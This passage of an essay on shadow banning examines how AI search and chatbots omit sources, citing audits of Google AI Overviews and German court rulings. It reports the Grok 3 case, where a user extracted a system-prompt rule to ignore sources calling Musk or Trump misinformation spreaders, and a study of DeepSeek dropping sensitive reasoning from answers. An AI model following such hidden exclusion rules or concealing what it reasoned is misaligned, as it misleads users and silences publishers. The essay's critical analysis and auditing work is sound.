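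China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, give users rights but also openly direct which speech is promoted. Platforms must tell users that an algorithm is making recommendations, explain its basic principles, let them switch off personalisation, and provide a channel for complaints. Platforms must also promote "mainstream values" and display approved content prominently, for example on home pages and in lists of popular searches. A user might therefore be told clearly that a post ranked low because the state disfavours its message. Friedmann (2026) concludes in *Great Disappearance Acts* that neither these rules nor the EU's AI Act ensures fairness, transparency and redress for shadow-banned users.

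### Whether the law should require notice

The first argument for a legal right to notice is that a company giving notice voluntarily can choose what to disclose and change its mind. Another argument is based on human rights. Martínez Elebi and Cortés Roshdestvensky cite the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which treats expression and its dissemination as inseparable. On that view, someone who lowers a post's reach interferes with the speech itself and should have to justify it. That supports a right to know when a platform has deliberately made an audience smaller.

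Critics reply that notifying users destroys a useful tool. Shadow bans work on some trolls because they keep posting without realising that nobody can see their posts. Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) argues that the Mekić judgment turns a shadow ban into a "hey, troll, come yell at me" notice. Someone who learns that a platform has hidden their abuse may well open a new account and start again.

That is a drawback, and Article 17 handles it badly. Its main exception covers deceptive bulk advertising, so a platform need not notify a seller of fake watches but must notify a man who sends threats to one woman every night. For everyone outside the exceptions, the duty applies from the day the restriction begins. The law could instead allow a short delay in cases of harassment, provided the platform records each delay and an independent auditor checks a sample. Abolishing the duty would be a poor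 solution because it would also leave people like Mekić uninformed.

Leerssen has raised concerns about the burden on platforms but considers it mostly theoretical for now, because so many users still receive no explanation. If notices ever became excessive, courts could exempt trivial restrictions. A platform could also group notices, so that someone with 40 demoted replies gets one message listing them all. Sending the message should cost little, since a platform that has applied a label already knows which post it labeled, which rule it applied and what effect the label has. Reviewing the appeals that follow would cost more, but much of that expense comes from the platform's own errors.

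The most serious objection is that governments could use their power over demotion to steer speech. A duty to notify users covers every restricted post, whatever opinion it expresses, and doesn't tell the platform what to demote. It can even expose official pressure, since a platform that restricts a post as illegal has to cite the law it relied on. Lawmakers can adopt this duty without also requiring platforms to reduce broadly defined "risks" in their recommender systems. The objection applies much more strongly to that requirement, because officials can influence which speech counts as a risk.

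Officials can abuse even a neutral duty if they choose whom to investigate. A government could punish missing notices at a platform that hosts its critics and overlook them at a friendly one. Users who can sue don't depend on officials, but few will spend years in court over $1.87. Fixed compensation for each missing notice would give more people a reason to sue, and organisations such as Bits of Freedom can bring cases that no single user could afford.

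## Sources left out of AI search and chatbot answers

Readers can usually still find a demoted post, but an AI search engine may leave a source out of its answer altogether. Suppose the journalist publishes the hospital story on a local news site, and someone in the town asks an AI search engine, "Is our hospital closing?" They get a paragraph with a few citations instead of a page of links. Most AI search engines use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a language model writes an answer from documents that the system has just looked up, and the system can leave the article out at any stage of this process.

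| Stage | What the system does | How the hospital article may drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriting | Turns the question into one or more searches | The searches aim at official statements and miss local news |
| Retrieval | Fetches the pages closest in meaning to each search | The site blocks the system's crawler, or the article uses different terms |
| Reranking | Scores the fetched pages again and keeps the best | The scoring model favours well-known outlets |
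| Selection | Gives the language model a few pages, along with the company's instructions | An instruction excludes the article, or longer pages fill the space |
| Summary | Writes the answer and attaches citations | The answer cites the article but takes its facts from a press release |

Friedmann describes retrieval as comparing lists of numbers, which is also how X finds candidate posts. The company's standing instructions to the model, called a *system prompt*, come before the user's question.

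### Why an omission is hard to notice

If an article ranks 14th in an ordinary search, readers can still find it on the second page and the journalist who wrote it can check its position, but an AI answer has no second page. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 of the AI summaries that Google places above its search results and found that a typical one cited eight pages. Outsiders can't tell whether Google's system ranked a missing page ninth or didn't rank it at all.

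The answer can also change from one search to the next. In a lawsuit decided in May, a publisher showed a regional court in Munich two different overviews for the same search, made six days apart (LG München I, 2026). If Google cited the hospital article in 30% of its answers to a question, the article would be missing from five answers in a row about one time in six, so a journalist who checked five times could easily suspect a ban that didn't exist.

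Demotion is even harder for small sites to detect. More than half of the sites in Xu and colleagues' data were cited only once in 40 days, so their owners could learn nothing from a fall to zero.

### Grok's instruction to ignore certain sources

In February 2025, users discovered a rule that removed sources from the answers of Grok 3, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to eWeek, an X user asked the chatbot to print all the instructions it followed when answering "Who is the biggest disinformation spreader on X?" One instruction was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat reported that a user known as Wyatt Walls published screenshots.

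Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the instruction. Without his confirmation, the screenshots would have been doubtful evidence, because chatbots sometimes make up instructions when people ask for them. According to Fortune (2025), he said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, and he later said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said Musk had played no part. The Decoder (2025) quotes him calling the change "obviously not in line with our values" and saying xAI reversed it once users reported it.

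Outsiders can't check who approved the instruction, but it was indefensible whoever wrote it. It excluded sources for reaching a particular conclusion about two named people, one of them xAI's owner, no matter how good the sources' evidence was. It also failed Kant's publicity test in practice, since xAI dropped it as soon as the public found out.

According to Latin Times, Babuschkin said xAI deliberately leaves its system prompts unprotected so that users can see what it asks of Grok. In May 2025, after another unauthorised change, the company promised to publish the prompt. With a published prompt, anyone with access to the same model and search tool could ask 500 questions with the suspicious line and 500 without it, then count the sources that disappear. Outsiders can hardly ever run such a comparison on a social media feed.

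But a published prompt covers only one stage of the process. It doesn't show which pages the search missed, whether the company blocks certain sites, or what the model learned in training. Readers also have to trust that the published version is the one in use, and the model may not follow it closely. Walls briefly got Grok to criticise Musk and Trump despite the instruction, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok often contradicted Musk's political views. Auditors therefore need to test the answers as well as read the prompt.

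### What AI search cites and what it leaves out

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026. Of the domains that Google's overviews cited, 29.8% did not appear among the first-page results for the same search. Overviews therefore bring in other sources, but this figure does not measure how many they leave out.

To measure omissions, researchers have to start from the ordinary search results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) did this for medical questions and found that Google's AI overviews left out 55.6% of the 14,443 pages among the top five results. This figure doesn't measure wrongful omission, because several pages may give the same advice and an answer needs only one of them.

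Omissions matter more if they mostly affect one kind of source. In the medical audit, university and government health sites appeared more often in the ordinary results, and commercial health publishers appeared more often in the AI overviews. Xu and colleagues seem to contradict this. They found that overviews cited more credible domains than the first page of results did, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both findings may be right, because two-thirds of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sport or entertainment and only 0.5% were about health. Their credibility scores were also designed for news sites, and covered 60% of the overviews' citations and 49% of the first-page links.

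Google showed AI overviews for 65% of searches phrased as questions but only 7.5% of searches about politics. Overviews therefore pose less of a risk to political sources than chatbots, which normally answer whatever people ask.

An AI answer can also cite a source and barely use it. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 questions to several systems, including Google and a version of GPT that searches the web. For a sample of 1,100 questions per system, they split each answer into individual factual statements and used a language model to estimate how much each cited page supported them. Google's overviews reflected some kinds of source much less than they reflected the average source cited in the same answer.

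| Type of source cited by Google's overviews | Support for the answer, compared with the average source |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 5.4 percentage points higher |
| Pages with negative language | 13.8 points lower |
| Pages under 200 words | 17.7 points lower |
| Social media and forums | 22.1 points lower |

An AI overview may cite a forum where patients describe a hospital's failings but take its account of the hospital from other sources. The citation makes the answer look more balanced than it is. However, Huang and colleagues measured negative wording, not criticism, and did not judge whether any source deserved more weight. In a subsample, most of the gap for short pages disappeared when they averaged over all of a page's passages instead of taking its best one.

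People also get different sources depending on which system they ask. The 100 domains that the searching version of GPT cited most overlapped by only 25% with those in Google's ordinary results. Just 0.1% of its citations were to social media, compared with 8.5% for Google's overviews. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises an audit of 11,500 searches in which even Google's own products (Google Search, AI Overviews and the Gemini chatbot) had little overlap in the sources they retrieved. The two AI systems favoured content that Google owns.

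*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that a single site accounted for 27.1% of the source listings in Baidu's Chinese-language overviews, compared with 6.6% in Google's. According to the audit, similar answers can also rest on very different sources. An auditor who compares only the wording of answers would miss that a publisher had disappeared from the sources.

### Political leaning and political silence

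*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that right-leaning outlets received between 0.3% and 1.2% of the news citations from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models, while left-leaning outlets received between 14.5% and 26.3%. The gap needs explaining, but it doesn't show that anyone demoted conservative outlets, because the shares depend on what people asked, which outlets had covered it, which outlets allowed crawlers, and how the raters classified them.

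Ordinary search provides a partial baseline for judging political slant in AI search. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that, for its set of questions, the sources returned by every engine, including the traditional ones, leaned left on average. Some of the imbalance in AI search may therefore come from ordinary search. To isolate what the AI adds, an auditor could give the model equally relevant and reliable articles from left-leaning and right-leaning sources and count how many of each it cites.

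A chatbot can also leave out a viewpoint when it answers without searching. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) reports an audit of DeepSeek, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. When the model was asked politically sensitive questions, sensitive material often appeared in its reasoning but was missing or reworded in the final answer. The reasoning shows that the model had produced the material, which a short answer alone would not show. Final answers are usually shorter than the reasoning anyway, so auditors should make the same comparison for harmless questions. They can't use this method on a system that hides its reasoning.

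### Whether an omission is a shadow ban

Friedmann treats generative search and shadow banning as two opaque ways of diverting traffic from the people who produced the content. Shadow banning does so intentionally, while generative search does so unintentionally, "at least at first sight". In Friedmann's view, both cut speakers off from their audience and give a few companies control over public debate.

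AI summaries reduce visits to websites, including those they cite. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%, and Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on a source in the summary in only 1% of visits. Wikipedia was the most cited site in Huang and colleagues' audit and had more influence on the summaries than most other sources, yet research cited by Xu and colleagues estimates that overviews reduced traffic to its English edition by about 15%. A publisher therefore can't infer from falling traffic that an AI curator has demoted it.

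The term "shadow ban" suggests that a publisher has lost a place it would otherwise have had. Nobody has a right to be one of the eight sources cited in an answer, just as nobody has a right to a particular job, but on Lazar's comparison between the two, a publisher can still object to being left out for an irrelevant reason. Leerssen's baseline can also be used here, by comparing the sources cited with those the same system would cite without the rule.

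By that standard, Grok's instruction was close to a shadow ban. It targeted a kind of source, and xAI didn't tell the affected publishers, although a user could extract the instruction. If a reranker ranks a short article lower because it has learned to prefer long pages, that is a learned demotion. If eight other pages answered the question better, the publisher has been neither banned nor demoted. Calling all three "shadow bans" would make it harder to identify cases like Grok's, which are the easiest to prove and reverse.

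Friedmann's point about dependence still strengthens publishers' claim to fair treatment. Google handles about 90% of searches, so few sites can realistically leave it. Xu and colleagues note that in spring 2026, the controls that kept a page out of AI Overviews also affected how it appeared in ordinary search.

### The Munich ruling

The Munich case concerned a claim that an AI answer had added. In January 2026, the publisher searched for the name of its online shop together with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. Google's AI overview began with "Yes" and linked the company to subscription traps. According to PPC Land, the first source the overview cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

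On 28 May LG München I ordered Google to stop repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement because the overview had its own wording and structure, and included claims that none of the linked pages made. Google argued that readers could check the links. The court replied that the overview made sense on its own and gave readers no reason to check. It added that people harmed by an invented claim would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the linked sites had never made it.

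The ruling may not last. Google plans to appeal and says the case concerns "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a Berlin decision four days later that reached the opposite result in a dispute over trademarks and unfair competition. The Berlin court reasoned that users understand an overview as a summary of other people's websites. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle the matter, because a court in Hamm has allowed an appeal to it in a similar case.

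Neither approach gives an omitted source a right to appear. The Munich reasoning implies that Google can't blame the web for a selection its own algorithms made. But a newspaper is responsible for what it prints and still owes no explanation to people it didn't quote. If overviews are Google's own statements, Google can claim the same editorial freedom, as American platforms already do for their feeds. Publishers who want to be included might therefore do better under the Berlin view, since it is easier to impose a duty of fair treatment on a service that summarises other people's pages.

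An omission can also make an answer misleading. Suppose an overview says that a doctor was charged with fraud but leaves out the acquittal, which a newspaper reported. The doctor could argue that Google made a false statement, but the newspaper would have no such claim. The court said that Google could check a disputed overview against the pages it was based on. That would catch an invented statement but not this omission, because the newspaper's report isn't one of those pages.

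### Notice and appeal for omitted sources

A search engine can't send a notice for every answer that leaves a page out, and most omissions involve no judgement about the publisher. The EU's statement-of-reasons requirement is also poorly suited to these omissions, because it covers restrictions on content that users supply to a hosting service, and the Munich court held that Google is not merely a host when it shows an overview.

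A company can still tell site owners about rules that affect them. If it has blocked a domain, lowered its quality rating or instructed the model to ignore sources of its kind, it should notify the owner and give them a chance to object. It should also disclose paid agreements with publishers. Friedmann points out that large publishers can negotiate licences with AI companies, while small ones lack the bargaining power to do so. If a licence makes the system more likely to cite a publisher, readers and competitors should know.

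When no such rule explains an omission, a monthly report could show the stage at which a site's pages were dropped. Suppose the local news site had relevant articles for 1,000 questions about health care in the area. The system retrieved them for 600 questions, kept them after reranking for 40 and cited them for 35. The publisher would learn that its crawler settings and writing style were probably not the main problem, and could ask why reranking removed so many articles. Marketing firms would use such reports to design pages that score well in reranking, so the company should report monthly totals, not scores for each page.

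An appeal could test whether omitting a source changed the answer. A reviewer would run the question several times with and without the missing source. If adding the source changes "The hospital has no plans to close" to "The board will vote on closure in March", the omission mattered and the company should find out which stage caused it. If the answer stays the same, the source was probably redundant. People without a website could also appeal; for example, a patients' group whose only statement is a forum post could submit that post for testing. A successful appeal would entitle them to a corrected answer, but not to a citation in every future one.

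The Munich publishers could at least show the court the false sentences. But when they complained on 2 February, Google said it couldn't process their email and sent them to an online form. Three weeks later, it asked for more information. Google's overviews eventually warned readers not to confuse the company with a dubious firm, but the court still granted the order because the false claims could return. For the same reason, a search engine that corrects an omission should keep repeating the question to check that the source hasn't dropped out again.
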